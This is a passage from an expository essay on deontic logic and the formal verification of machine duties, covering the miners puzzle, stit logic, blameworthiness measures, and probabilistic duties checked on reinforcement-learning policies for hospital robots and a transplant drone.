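- in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense, supposing the agent's beliefs about those facts were true;
- in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense, supposing the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true.

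Parfit recommended using all of these senses, because people who use only some of them may disagree needlessly. For example, a nurse who says the robot did wrong and a technician who says it did nothing wrong may be using "wrong" in different senses.

But the robot either alerts a nurse or it doesn't, so its designers need to know which sense should guide it. Many philosophers also think that only one standard can determine what somebody ought to do overall. Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, discusses the three main candidates, which largely match Parfit's senses. Duty depends on the facts according to the Objective View, on the agent's beliefs according to the Subjective View, and on the agent's evidence according to the Prospective View.

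The Objective View fits the way people ask for advice. Somebody who asks "What ought I to do?" usually wants to learn about the world, not about their own state of mind. The Subjective View has the advantage that an agent can always act on it, since everyone has to act on their beliefs anyway. But it also rewards carelessness. A robot that never opens the maintenance log can never breach a duty that depends on what the log contains, and a manufacturer could make its robots breach fewer duties by removing their sensors.

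Zimmerman gives the best-known defence of the Prospective View in his 2008 book *Living with Uncertainty*. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he holds, as a first approximation, that people should always choose the "prospectively best" option, meaning the one that is morally most reasonable for them to choose. The robot with the faulty sensor fails this test because the log made trusting the sensor unreasonable, though it would have passed if the log had been clean.

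It is hard to decide which evidence counts. If the robot needs ten minutes to download the log, does it have that evidence? The details of the view are not settled either. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* recounts that a challenge from Smith led Zimmerman to revise the view significantly in a later book, where he still defends the general approach.

### Ten miners in one of two shafts

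Zimmerman argues against the Objective View with variants of a case that Donald Regan published in 1980. The most famous version appears in Kolodny and MacFarlane's *Ifs and Oughts* (2010). Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and nobody knows which. Flood water is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. All ten miners survive if the rescuers block the shaft they are in, and all ten drown if the rescuers block the other. If the rescuers block neither, the water divides between the shafts and drowns only the miner lowest down.

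| Action | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Expected number saved at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. More generally, if p is the probability that the miners are in shaft A, blocking A saves 10p miners on average and blocking neither saves 9, so blocking A is the better choice only when p exceeds 0.9.

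This is awkward for the Objective View. The rescuers don't know which act is best on the facts, but they know that blocking the right shaft would save everybody, so blocking neither can't be best. G. E. Moore, an early defender of the view, allowed that people can be justified in saying they ought to do something if it is *probably* best on the facts. But that doesn't justify the rescuers in saying they ought to block neither, since doing so is certainly not best.

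Kolodny and MacFarlane doubt that Moore's reply works in other cases either. A driver approaching a blind country crossing can be nearly sure that nothing is coming, so speeding through is very probably the best act on the facts, but it would still be wrong. If the only hazard were a mud puddle, speeding might be fine, even with the same probabilities and the same ranking of outcomes. What an agent ought to do therefore depends on *how much* better or worse the outcomes are, and the objective "ought" does not contain that information.

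*Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* (Spencer, 2021) describes the rescuers as people who subjectively ought to do what they know is objectively wrong. Some objectivists accept this and reply that a conscientious person tries to avoid the gravest wrongs as well as to do what is right, and may knowingly commit a small wrong to avoid risking a terrible one. The reply is consistent, but a designer who accepted it would still need a further rule for which wrongs the machine should risk, and that rule would largely determine what the machine does.

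Advice is hard to explain if duty depends on the agent's own information. Suppose an adviser who knows where the miners are tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A." If "ought" means "best given what you know", the adviser is mistaken, because the rescuers had already answered correctly. One possible reply is that the advice becomes true by giving the rescuers new evidence. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this does not explain the "No", which expresses disagreement, and that it fails whenever the rescuers have reason to distrust the adviser. A remote operator who overrides a robot is in much the same position. The operator usually means that the robot is about to do the wrong thing, even if it has reasoned perfectly from its sensor readings.

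### Two good rules and a bad conclusion

Kolodny and MacFarlane are mainly interested in an argument that the rescuers might go through while they decide:

1. If the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A.
2. If the miners are in shaft B, we ought to block shaft B.
3. The miners are in shaft A or in shaft B.
4. So either we ought to block shaft A, or we ought to block shaft B.

The first three lines look true, but the fourth is bad advice. The argument seems to use only reasoning by cases and modus ponens, the rule that "Q" follows from "if P, then Q" and "P".

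Engineers who write and verify a machine's rules one at a time can fall into the same trap. Suppose they express the first two lines in temporal logic:

G (in_A → block_A)

G (in_B → block_B)

A machine can satisfy both rules on every run only if it always blocks the correct shaft, which requires knowledge it does not have. A cautious machine that never blocks either shaft breaks the first rule whenever the miners are in A and the second whenever they are in B, so a model checker reports that it fails both. A reckless machine that always blocks A does better when each rule is checked separately. It fails only the second rule, because the first does not apply when the miners are in B.

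An objectivist accepts line 4 and thinks that both rules are fine and the machine only needs a better way to locate miners. This may be right, but the engineers still have to decide what the machine should do until it has one.

A subjectivist replaces the first two lines with weaker ones, under which the rescuers ought to block a shaft if they *know* that the miners are in it. The bad conclusion no longer follows, because the rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in. Kolodny and MacFarlane consider the loss of the original conditionals a significant drawback, since those conditionals seem perfectly acceptable to anyone deliberating about the rescue. Engineers may not mind losing them, but the cautious machine and the reckless one both satisfy the weaker rules, because neither ever knows where the miners are. Another rule is needed for what a machine ought to do when it doesn't know.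 The rescue rule for the robot on the grid had the same gap, because it covered only people whom the robot believed it could safely reach.

Another diagnosis is that "ought" is ambiguous. The first two lines concern what is best on the facts, "block neither" concerns what is best on the evidence, and the two never conflict. A verifier who accepts this needs two operators and must not mix them in a proof. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that two senses will not be enough. They imagine an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but understands the water better than the rescuers do, and who can see that blocking A is what will guarantee nine survivors. "You ought to block A" is then good advice, although it is best neither on the facts nor on the rescuers' evidence. They use Frank Jackson's phrase for the resulting multiplication of senses, an "annoying profusion of oughts". For machines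 the profusion may be accurate, since a robot, its operator and the hospital's control room have different evidence.

Kolodny and MacFarlane show that, in the usual semantics, the rescuers ought to block a shaft even if the rules are read with wide scope. On that reading, "ought" applies to the whole conditional: it ought to be the case that, if the miners are in A, the rescuers block A. It doesn't follow from this rule and the miners being in A that the rescuers ought to block A. But in the usual semantics, what ought to be is what holds in all the ideal worlds, and these are among the worlds that might, for all anyone knows, be actual. The miners are in A or in B in every such world. The wide-scope rules therefore imply that the rescuers block a shaft in every ideal world, so they ought to block a shaft. The temporal-logic rules led to the same result.

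Some deontic logicians instead treat "if … ought" as a single operator, O(block A | in A), which is true when the rescuers block A in all the most ideal worlds where the miners are in A. The bad conclusion then does not follow, because what is ideal given A and what is ideal given B need not determine what is ideal given only "A or B". Kolodny and MacFarlane think it would be a miracle if every known language expressed this one operator by combining a word for "if" with a word for obligation. This is a good objection to a theory of English, but it matters little to engineers, who can invent their own notation. If they use this one, they at least have to write a separate rule for each state of information.

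Kolodny and MacFarlane's own solution is to reject modus ponens for conditionals of this kind. They evaluate "ought" relative to an information state i, the set of worlds compatible with what is known. A function d selects the most ideal worlds given that information, and "it ought to be that p" is true when p holds throughout d(i). The word "if" temporarily shrinks i. Line 1 is true because blocking A is ideal once the worlds where the miners are in B are removed. But even if the miners are in A, the rescuers' information still includes worlds where the miners are in B, and given that information it is false that the rescuers ought to block A. The modus ponens step then has true premises and a false conclusion.

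Kolodny and MacFarlane give up modus ponens as a general rule, but they show that most everyday uses survive. The inference is safe when the "if" part is already known, because then i does not shrink. It is also safe when the condition is an ordinary factual one and the conclusion does not depend on information. For example, if miners in A would have a jackhammer and miners in B would have a blowtorch, the rescuers can conclude that the miners have one or the other. A machine may therefore apply a rule once it has established the rule's condition. But a planner that reasons "suppose they are in A … now suppose they are in B" must not draw an unconditional "ought" from those suppositions. It also should not reason backwards from an "ought" to a fact. A theorem prover that did so could deduce from "we ought to block neither" and line 1 that the miners are not in shaft A, even though neither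 premise is evidence of where they are.

Other philosophers doubt that modus ponens is to blame. Nate Charlow argues that rejecting it leaves the puzzle unexplained, and that explaining it requires reconsidering how information affects the ranking of acts. In a separate paper, *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, Charlow reports fairly broad agreement that a suitable definition of logical consequence avoids Kolodny and MacFarlane's challenge. Silk, in *Evidence Sensitivity in Weak Necessity Deontic Modals*, grants that the standard semantics could be adapted to handle the miners case, but argues for an information-sensitive semantics of the general kind Kolodny and MacFarlane propose. Caso (2026), however, in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, keeps the standard possible-world meanings but still makes modus ponens invalid.

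Charlow's point that the ranking of outcomes can depend on what the agent knows seems the most useful one for verification, and Kolodny and MacFarlane's semantics already allows for it. A world in which both shafts stay open can rank above one in which shaft A is blocked if the agent doesn't know which shaft the miners are in, but it ranks below if the agent knows they are in A. A fixed ranking of outcomes cannot reproduce this change, however carefully an engineer verifies it.

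### Dominance or expected value?

Kolodny and MacFarlane deliberately leave open how d ranks worlds. The logician John Horty offers one proposal that needs no probabilities. He works in "stit" logic (short for "seeing to it that"), which describes what an agent's choice guarantees rather than the action itself. In Horty's theory, one act dominates another if its result is at least as good in every relevant circumstance and better in at least one. When the options are finite, an agent ought to see to it that p if every undominated act guarantees p.

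This test eliminates none of the three acts in the table of miners. Blocking A is better than blocking neither if the miners are in A and worse if they are in B, and the ranking of every other pair of acts also depends on where the miners are. The test would eliminate a fourth act that saved eight miners wherever they were, because blocking neither saves nine in both cases.

Dominance is reliable only if the acts cannot influence the circumstances. The one-sentence abstract of Charlow's paper on dominance reads "If modus ponens is valid, you should take up smoking." Because smoking makes cancer more likely, someone who enjoys smoking cannot use dominance to justify it, even if they would find smoking more pleasant whether or not they get cancer.

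Horty's original theory has another difficulty when the important facts are already settled. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, discuss a puzzle by Horty and Eric Pacuit. Someone places a coin on a table and hides it from the agent, who wins 10 for betting correctly on which side is up, 0 for betting wrongly and 5 for not betting. If the coin lies heads up, the only relevant circumstances are ones in which it is heads, so the theory implies that the agent ought to bet heads. This duty is fact-relative, and the agent has no way of knowing about it.

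Horty's *Epistemic Oughts in Stit Semantics* (2019) extends the comparison to every situation that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. This requires identifying the "same" action in different situations, so Horty uses the action types that *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit 2017) added to the logic. "Bet heads" is one such type, and it wins in one situation and loses in the other. One type dominates another if it does at least as well in all the situations the agent cannot tell apart, and better in some. An agent has an epistemic duty to bring about p if every undominated type guarantees p in all those situations.

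Action types also explain why the rescuers have no epistemic duty to save all ten miners. Whichever shaft the miners are in, some available act would save them all, but no single type of act would do so in both cases. "Block the correct shaft" does not name a type the rescuers can knowingly carry out.

Broersen and Ramírez Abarca dispute the need for action types, which they think have serious technical drawbacks. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) uses separate operators for objective and subjective duties, and is designed to deal with Horty's puzzles. A verifier with both operators could check separately whether a machine did what was best given the facts and whether it did what was best given what it knew.

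Horty's epistemic ought removes the supposed duty to block a shaft in the miners puzzle, but it does not forbid the rescuers from gambling on one. To forbid that, the logic needs probabilities and numerical values for the outcomes. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) represents beliefs as probabilities and ranks acts by expected utility, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking neither is the only permitted act. The next section explains Expected Act Utilitarian logic, which uses a similar idea.

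In the coin example, a bet at even odds is worth 5 on average, the same as not betting. If the payment for not betting rises to 9, not betting has the higher expected value, and if the payment drops to 1, betting does. The dominance test rules out no option in any of the three versions, because it depends only on the order of the outcomes, which stays the same.

Errors in the probabilities can change a verdict based on expected value, but not one based on dominance. In the miners case, expected value favours blocking shaft A only when the probability that the miners are there exceeds 0.9. A machine that puts this probability at 0.92, when its evidence supports only 0.85, will block A and save 8.5 miners on average, instead of the 9 it would save by blocking neither shaft. It will lose all ten on 15% of such occasions.

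### Blame after a bad result

Two rescue crews with the same information might both gamble on shaft A, with one crew saving everybody and the other drowning ten people. Judged by their beliefs and evidence, the crews did equally wrong, but most people would blame the second far more. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous in the 1970s under the name "moral luck". In one of Nagel's examples, a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked kills a child who runs into the road. An equally negligent driver who meets no child has much less to reproach himself for, although they differ only by chance.

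Those who reject moral luck hold that people deserve blame only for what they control, and neither driver controlled where the child was. Those who accept it reply that luck affects almost everything people do, so this principle would rule out most blame. One compromise is to blame both drivers equally for their negligence but hold that only the first owes an apology, and probably compensation, to the family.

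Results are a particularly poor basis for judging a machine's policy. The hospital robot completes 49 out of 50 trips by its short route without bumping anybody, so an investigator who looks only at accidents will miss most of its bad choices. The same investigator would fault a crew that correctly blocks neither shaft, because it loses a miner every time.

Blame is even harder to assign when the agent could have avoided being ignorant. In a 1983 paper on culpable ignorance, Holly Smith discussed a doctor who harms a premature baby with too much oxygen because he has not kept up with the medical journals. His treatment is reasonable given what he believes, which raises the question of whether he is to blame for the harm or only for not reading. Zimmerman takes up such questions in the last chapter of *Living with Uncertainty*, where he treats responsibility for what has already happened as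 a separate matter from what an agent ought to do.

An agent often has a duty to find out more before acting, but the miners case shows that this duty has limits. If the rescuers could learn for certain where the miners are, they would save ten instead of nine, so they should not wait for this information if the delay would lead to more than one death. Suppose they can only lower a microphone that identifies the correct shaft 85% of the time. Starting from even odds, its answer would raise the probability of one shaft to 0.85. This is below the 0.9 needed to justify blocking it, so the microphone is useless, because the rescuers should block neither shaft whatever they hear. With a microphone that is right 95% of the time, they should follow its answer, and would save 9.5 miners on average. A duty to inquire makes sense only if some possible answer would change what the agent does and the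 expected improvement outweighs whatever is lost by finding out.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure blameworthiness with probabilities assessed before the act. For an act a, an alternative b and a bad outcome φ, they start with how much more likely a makes the outcome:

δ(a, b, φ) = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if b))

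They then reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost more. With c for the cost of an act and N for a number larger than any of the costs, the degree of blameworthiness relative to b is

δ(a, b, φ) × (N − max(0, c(b) − c(a))) / N

The overall degree is the highest value for any available b. A larger N makes cost a weaker excuse.

Suppose the hospital robot takes the short route and the long route is its only alternative. Then δ for a bump is 0.02 − 0.001 = 0.019. If the long route costs 5 units more, because medicine may arrive late, and N is 20, the degree of blameworthiness for a bump is 0.019 × 15/20, or about 0.014. This figure is the same whether or not the robot bumps anyone.

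The degree of blameworthiness depends on whose probabilities go into the formula, so Parfit's three senses of "wrong" can give three different numbers. If we ignore the cost and the robot's software has an outdated figure of 0.001 for the short route, both routes are equally safe by the robot's own beliefs, and its degree of blameworthiness is 0. It is 0.019 by the evidence in the hospital's records, and 1 by the facts if a patient was about to step into the busy corridor and nobody was on the long route.

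The formula also measures blame for one outcome at a time, which can be misleading unless someone compares how bad the outcomes are. Blocking shaft A has a 0.5 chance of killing all ten miners, and blocking neither shaft has no chance of doing so, so a crew that blocks A has a degree of blame of 0.5 for ten deaths. But blocking neither is certain to kill at least one miner, and blocking A has only a 0.5 chance of that. A crew that makes the right choice and blocks neither therefore also has a degree of 0.5, for at least one death.

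Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition does not require the agent to have intended the harm, so it can be applied to people who never meant a robot to hurt anyone. They relate their "blameworthiness" roughly to what the psychologist Bernard Weiner calls responsibility, whereas his "blame" also requires intention. If the hospital could have corrected the outdated figure at almost no cost, and the robot would then have taken the long route, the hospital's degree of blameworthiness for a bump on any one trip is about 0.019. But its failure to correct the figure affects every trip. Over a thousand independent trips, at least one patient is almost certain to get bumped on the short route, compared with a probability of about 0.63 on the long one. The hospital's degree of blameworthiness for at least one patient getting bumped is therefore about 0.37, while the robot's, by its own beliefs, is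 still 0.

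## Can a duty be stated and checked with a probability in it?

The hospital robot cannot avoid every bump, so a sensible duty for it is to keep the chance of a bump low. PCTL can express a limit on that chance, as in P≤0.01 [F bump]. However, this formula only describes how a robot behaves. It is false of a robot that exceeds the limit, but it does not express that the robot *should* have kept within it.

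Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, distinguish four statements about a self-driving car. The car *will* change lanes, perhaps only because it hits a slippery patch. It *can* change lanes, though it may never do so. It *sees to it that* it changes lanes if its own action ensures the change. It *ought* to change lanes, whether or not it does. Ordinary temporal logic can express the first statement. Its operator G ("always") doesn't work for the fourth, because G p implies that p is true now, and machines sometimes fail in their duties. If an engineer writes the duty as G p and p turns out false, the result is a contradiction, from which any statement follows, so the engineer cannot specify what the machine should do next.

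The 2021 paper uses Horty's logic, which can express all four statements but contains no probabilities. It ranks actions by dominance, under which neither of the miners' shafts ranked above the other. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) uses a successor, called Expected Act Utilitarian logic, that ranks actions by expected value and allows PCTL formulas inside duties.

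### What the best actions guarantee

The logic represents the future as a tree. Each branching point is a "moment" at which the agent makes a decision, and each complete path through the tree is a "history". The logic treats an action as the set of histories that remain possible after the agent takes it. Every history has a numerical value, and every step from one moment to the next has a probability.

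An agent sees to it that A if A holds in every history its action leaves open. The robot cannot see to it that nobody gets bumped, because both routes leave open a history in which someone does. But it can see to it that the probability of a bump is at most 0.01, by taking the long route. The robot can therefore fulfil the duty if the probability is part of it.

To find out what the robot ought to do, the logic first assigns a value Q to each action K:

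Q(K) = Σ P(m′) × max Q(K′)

The sum covers every moment m′ that K may lead to, P(m′) is the probability of reaching that moment, and the maximum is over the actions K′ available there. The value of an action that leaves no further choices is the average value of its histories, weighted by their probabilities. An action is optimal if no other available action has a higher value. The agent α ought to see to it that A if *every* optimal action guarantees A. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write this as ⊗[α cstit: A].

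The numbers in one of their examples could describe the robot leaving the pharmacy. The east door is worth 7.5. The west door leads to a junction, where turning left is worth 7 and turning right is worth 6.8, so the west door is worth 7. The optimal action is to go east, and if every history through the east door passes the nurses' station, the robot ought to see to it that it passes the nurses' station.

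Suppose turning left is now worth 10, which makes the west door optimal, and that the robot passes the chapel only if it turns left. By the definition so far, the robot has no duty to pass the chapel, because going through the west door still leaves it free to turn right. This is an awkward result for a machine that follows a fixed policy and will certainly turn left.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a "strategic" ought, ⊗[α s-stit: A], which holds if every optimal *policy* guarantees A. The optimal policy takes the robot west and then left, so the robot has a strategic duty to pass the chapel. This version suits reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The program usually works in a Markov decision process. Following that process forward from its starting state produces a tree of the required kind, which has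 the same optimal policy.

### Checking a duty

To check whether a machine has a strategic duty to ensure φ, where φ is a PCTL formula, the algorithm takes three steps:

1. It computes the optimal policy by value iteration.
2. It deletes every action that the policy does not choose, which leaves a Markov chain.
3. It passes the chain to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which determines whether φ is true.

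By definition, the agent has a duty only if every optimal policy guarantees φ, but the algorithm checks just one optimal policy, breaking ties by a fixed rule. If two policies tie for optimal and only one satisfies φ, the algorithm may find a duty that the agent doesn't have. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas chose this approach for simplicity and note that a modified algorithm could check all the optimal policies.

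The speed test used a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states, 15 actions in each state and more than three million transitions. Checking a duty took between about 21 and 25 seconds on an ordinary laptop. Checking whether the agent had any policy that would ensure the same formula took 47 seconds or more. The duty is probably quicker to check because the second step discards most of the model, leaving fewer than 200,000 transitions. The test shows that the method can handle large models. The formulas concerned the angle of the pole and the position of the cart, so the test doesn't show that anyone can write good duties for such models.

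### A drone in high wind

In the main example, a drone carries a heart for transplant across a small grid to a hospital. Each move up, down, left or right succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the wind pushes the drone in one of the other directions. The drone earns 10 points for being at the hospital and loses 1 point for being anywhere else, so the policy that maximizes reward takes the shortest route. That route passes over a children's playground, where a spill of biohazardous material would be especially harmful.

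Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the drone this duty:

⊗[α s-stit: P≥0.75 [¬F playground]]

The drone ought to see to it that, with probability at least 0.75, it never enters the playground. It could not fulfil a duty to avoid the playground with certainty, because the wind limits even the safest policy to a 0.998 probability of staying out. The 0.75 threshold is only illustrative, and the paper recommends basing a real one on a risk analysis and on how much risk stakeholders will accept.

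The policy that earns the most reward almost never avoids the playground. The researchers compared three ways of changing the policy to meet the duty while still earning a high reward, without altering the reward function.

The first, a line search, starts from the safest policy and moves in 100 steps towards the policy with the highest reward, mixing the two in changing proportions. The probability of avoiding the playground falls throughout, and drops below 0.75 about halfway. The expected utility also falls at first and recovers only after about 40 steps. The policies are mixed at every move, so a drone following a mixture may set off on one route and then turn back towards the other, which would explain the dip. The safest policy is itself the best of the mixtures that meet the duty, so the search doesn't improve on it.

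The other two methods use gradients, which show how a small change in the policy would alter a quantity. One gradient points towards higher utility and the other towards a higher probability of avoiding the playground. The average-gradient method follows the average of the two. The alternating-gradient method follows the probability gradient while that probability is below 0.75 and the utility gradient otherwise.

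| Policy | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | near 0 | 142 |
| Line search | near 1 | about 110 |
| Average gradient | near 1 | just below 110 |
| Alternating gradient | around 0.75 | almost 120 |

The average gradient does not guarantee that the policy will reach the threshold, but here it made the drone much safer than the duty required. The alternating gradient gained about ten points of utility by taking all the risk the duty allows. Over a hundred flights, the drone would enter the playground about 25 times, compared with hardly ever under the other two methods. An optimiser will tend to take as much risk as a probability limit allows, so whoever chooses 0.75 should expect to get roughly 0.75. The policy also oscillates around the threshold as the method runs, so engineers need to check the version they install.

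Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tried a conditional duty. The drone may fly over the playground if it visits a checkpoint where staff inspect its cargo. They wrote the condition as

P≥0.75 [F playground] → P≥0.9 [F checkpoint]

and looked for a policy that either avoids the playground or visits the checkpoint. Visiting the checkpoint gave an expected utility below 40, so they chose to avoid the playground. The result depends on the drone's lack of memory. Its policy chooses a move from its present position alone, so it cannot switch to the short route after an inspection. With memory, they note, visiting the checkpoint would have been the better choice.

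The formula is weaker than the duty. A drone that enters the playground on 70% of its flights and never visits the checkpoint satisfies the formula, because the "if" part is false. The formula connects two probabilities rather than two events on the same flight, as the duty does. A closer translation would be P≤0.1 [¬checkpoint U playground], where U means "until". This requires the drone to have at most a 0.1 probability of reaching the playground without visiting the checkpoint first.

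### When something has already gone wrong

A hospital's instructions for its robot should cover what to do after a failure. If the medicine cabinet ought to be full and isn't, somebody ought to order more medicine. Deontic logicians call this second duty a "contrary-to-duty" obligation because it applies only when the first duty has not been met. Such obligations can't be expressed when duties are written with G, because breaching a duty then produces a contradiction. Expected Act Utilitarian logic can express them because "the agent ought to ensure A" and "A is false" can both be true.

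The researchers placed a high reward on the checkpoint, which gave the drone a duty to make a move with at least a 0.7 chance of reaching it. If the wind carried the drone north towards the playground instead, the drone acquired a duty to make a move with at least a 0.6 chance of returning to the start, where it could try again. To check the second duty, the researchers forced the drone north and ran the model checker from there.

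Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe the slip north as a violation of the first duty. But that duty required only a 0.7 chance of success. A drone that chose the right move had that chance, so it fulfilled the duty even though it slipped. An accident investigator therefore cannot prove a breach of this kind of duty from a single bad flight, and needs either the policy and a model of the wind or the records of many flights. The duty to return to the start is still sensible, but it applies after a bad outcome, which may occur without any breach.

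### Learning behind a shield

In the cases so far, the designers have known the rewards in advance. An agent that has to discover the rewards by exploring may break its duty while it learns. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prevent this with a shield, a component that blocks any action that would violate a specified property.

The researchers tested shielded learning on 24 randomly generated grids. Each grid contained ten pits that deducted 10 points and ended the run, ten coins worth 5 points each and a goal worth 10. The agent's duty was to have a probability greater than 0.75 of avoiding every coin. Coins are harmless, but the researchers chose this duty because it conflicts with the reward.

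One group of agents learned behind the shield by following only the utility gradient. The shield kept them from taking forbidden actions, but they did not learn to avoid the coins. Without the shield, their calculated probability of meeting the duty was below 0.2 on average. An engineer who saw only that the agents took no forbidden actions during training could easily conclude that the shield was no longer necessary.

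Other agents learned behind the shield with the alternating gradient, which raises both the reward and the probability of meeting the duty. Their policies improved, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest that engineers could then remove the shield to save computing power. The results only partly support this, because average compliance rose towards the threshold but levelled out below it. At least some policies therefore did not meet the duty on their own, so engineers should check each policy without the shield before removing it.

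### Improving a policy one state at a time

Gradient methods do not show that the resulting policy is the best one that meets the duty. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, aim for a partial guarantee. Their method starts from a policy that meets the probability limit and revises it one state at a time:

1. For each action available in the state, it calculates the probability of satisfying the formula if the agent takes that action now and follows the current policy afterwards.
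2. It discards the actions for which this probability is below the limit.
3. From the remaining actions, it picks the one with the highest expected utility, and switches to it if that improves the policy.
4. It moves on to the next state and continues until a full round produces no changes.

Makarova and Abbas present a proof that this process ends in a local optimum. The resulting policy still meets the limit, and no permitted change in a single state would improve it. A policy that differs from it in several states may be much better.

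The second step has a gap, however. The limit applies from the starting state, but the method tests it in whichever state it is revising. Suppose a robot must succeed with probability at least 0.5, and it has a 0.6 chance of reaching a junction and otherwise fails. Its current action at the junction succeeds with probability 0.9, so its overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which meets the limit. Another action there earns more reward and succeeds with probability 0.5. This action passes the test at the junction, so the robot adopts it, and its overall chance falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The proof assumes that every allowed change keeps the policy within the limit, but this one does not. Checking the whole policy from the starting state before accepting each change would close the gap.

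In their experiments, Makarova and Abbas found the true best policy by trying every possibility, which was practical because their two models had only four and six states. In the four-state model, their method found the best policy for both formulas they tried. The six-state model represented a robot on a grid that had to reach a particular square with probability at least 0.3. In this model, the method stopped at a policy worth 26.03, although the best was worth 78.71.

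The starting policy in that run differed from a best policy in only one state. The method came to a different state first, found an improvement there and never made the one change it needed. The test in the second step may have contributed. Under that best policy, the robot has no chance of reaching the target from the state that needed the change, so the test could reject the necessary action there, even though the robot's chance from the start would be 0.5.

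To escape such traps, the method can sometimes choose a permitted action at random. In one run, the robot had to reach a goal without first entering a hazard, with probability at least 0.85. The policy's value fell slightly, from 149.71 to 149.53, before the method found the best policy, which had a value of 168.42. But for this task, even the most successful setting reached the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs. Makarova and Abbas note that unlimited random exploration would eventually reach the best policy, but say this amounts to little more than trying every policy.

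### Does such a duty restrict anything?

In Expected Act Utilitarian logic, an agent's duties are whatever the best pursuit of its goals guarantees, so an agent that maximises its utility can never breach one. A fair objection is that a duty is usually understood to restrict how someone may pursue their goals, and these duties place no restriction on the pursuit of utility.

If the hospital robot's designers treat a bump as only twice as bad as a late delivery, the short route is optimal, and it guarantees a bump probability of 0.02. By the definition, the robot then ought to see to it that the probability of bumping a patient is *at least* 0.02. The drone's reward is likewise higher for the route over the playground, so the model checker would find no duty to avoid the playground, but a duty to enter it with high probability.

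Makarova and Abbas separate two rewards. The mission reward represents the agent's task. The "deontic" reward represents what is right, and the agent's duties are whatever is optimal under it. Duty and mission can conflict, and duty takes priority, so the agent should maximise its mission reward only among the policies that are best under the deontic reward. For example, a care robot's mission might be to finish the medication reminder, the shower and breakfast as quickly as possible. Its duties might require breakfast to follow the shower and medication to follow breakfast, except on fasting days, while allowing the person to linger over coffee.

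This answers the objection in principle, but nobody writes down the deontic reward. The designers write a PCTL formula, which the algorithm enforces. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge a further difficulty. Other researchers have proved that rewards that depend only on the current state cannot capture some temporal logic requirements, and they suspect the same is true of PCTL. The designers might then have to assign values to whole histories. To decide which histories deserve high values, they would need a logical statement of what is right, which is what the values were supposed to provide. Makarova and Abbas admit that this circularity seems to make the deontic reward unnecessary, contrary to the basic premise of the logic.

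Probability limits create another problem if policies can include random choices. The hospital policy that takes the short route on 40% of trips keeps the overall bump probability at 0.0086, within the limit of 0.01. If every policy within the limit is optimal under the deontic reward, this mixture has the same expected value as always taking the long route. The expected value of a mixture is the weighted average of its parts, so the short route must have that value too. The short route is then also optimal, although its bump probability of 0.02 exceeds the limit. The designers could avoid this by making the deontic reward penalise every bump, but then only the long route would be optimal, even though the limit allows the short route on some trips. Makarova and Abbas consider only policies without random choices, to which this argument does not apply, but the methods that Shea-Blymyer and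 Abbas used for the drone rely on random choices.

The objection therefore succeeds against the logic as an account of where duties come from, but it hardly affects the algorithms. The update methods treat the formula as an outside constraint and would work the same way if nobody called it a duty. The model checker is also useful if engineers read its results as consequences of the reward they chose. If a hospital learned that its reward commits the robot to a 0.02 chance of a bump, it would have good reason to change the reward.

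### Doing one's best

Expected Act Utilitarian logic treats other people as part of the environment, like the wind, and uses one set of probabilities for all of it. *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic* (Broersen, 2011) instead uses the agent's own beliefs about what other agents are choosing at the same moment. It defines an attempt to bring something about as the choice that maximises the chance of success.

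Suppose the hospital robot meets a nurse in a corridor and both step aside at once. The robot believes with probability 0.8 that she will step towards the wall, so it steps towards the middle. She also steps towards the middle, and they collide. In Broersen's sense the robot attempted to avoid her, and it would have done so even if its belief was badly mistaken. A proof that a robot always makes such attempts would be close to Fisher's claim that verifying his rational agents establishes what they try to do. Broersen connects attempts with debates about responsibility and liability, where it often matters whether someone tried to prevent a harm.

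A duty to attempt something differs from a duty to meet a probability threshold. If the idea of an attempt is extended to the wind, a drone that attempts to avoid the playground must follow the 0.998 policy. A drone that settles for 0.75 fulfils its threshold duty without making an attempt in this sense. An agent whose best option has a 0.1 chance of success still makes an attempt by choosing it, though it would fail almost any threshold. A best-effort duty can therefore always be fulfilled, but it does not let the drone accept a lower chance of avoiding the playground in order to deliver the heart sooner.

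### Degrees of risk

Some researchers write ethical rules containing numbers that are not probabilities. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. For example, "The patient's condition is severe" might be true to degree 0.9, which means that the condition fits the word "severe" rather well, not that there is a 90% chance that it is severe.

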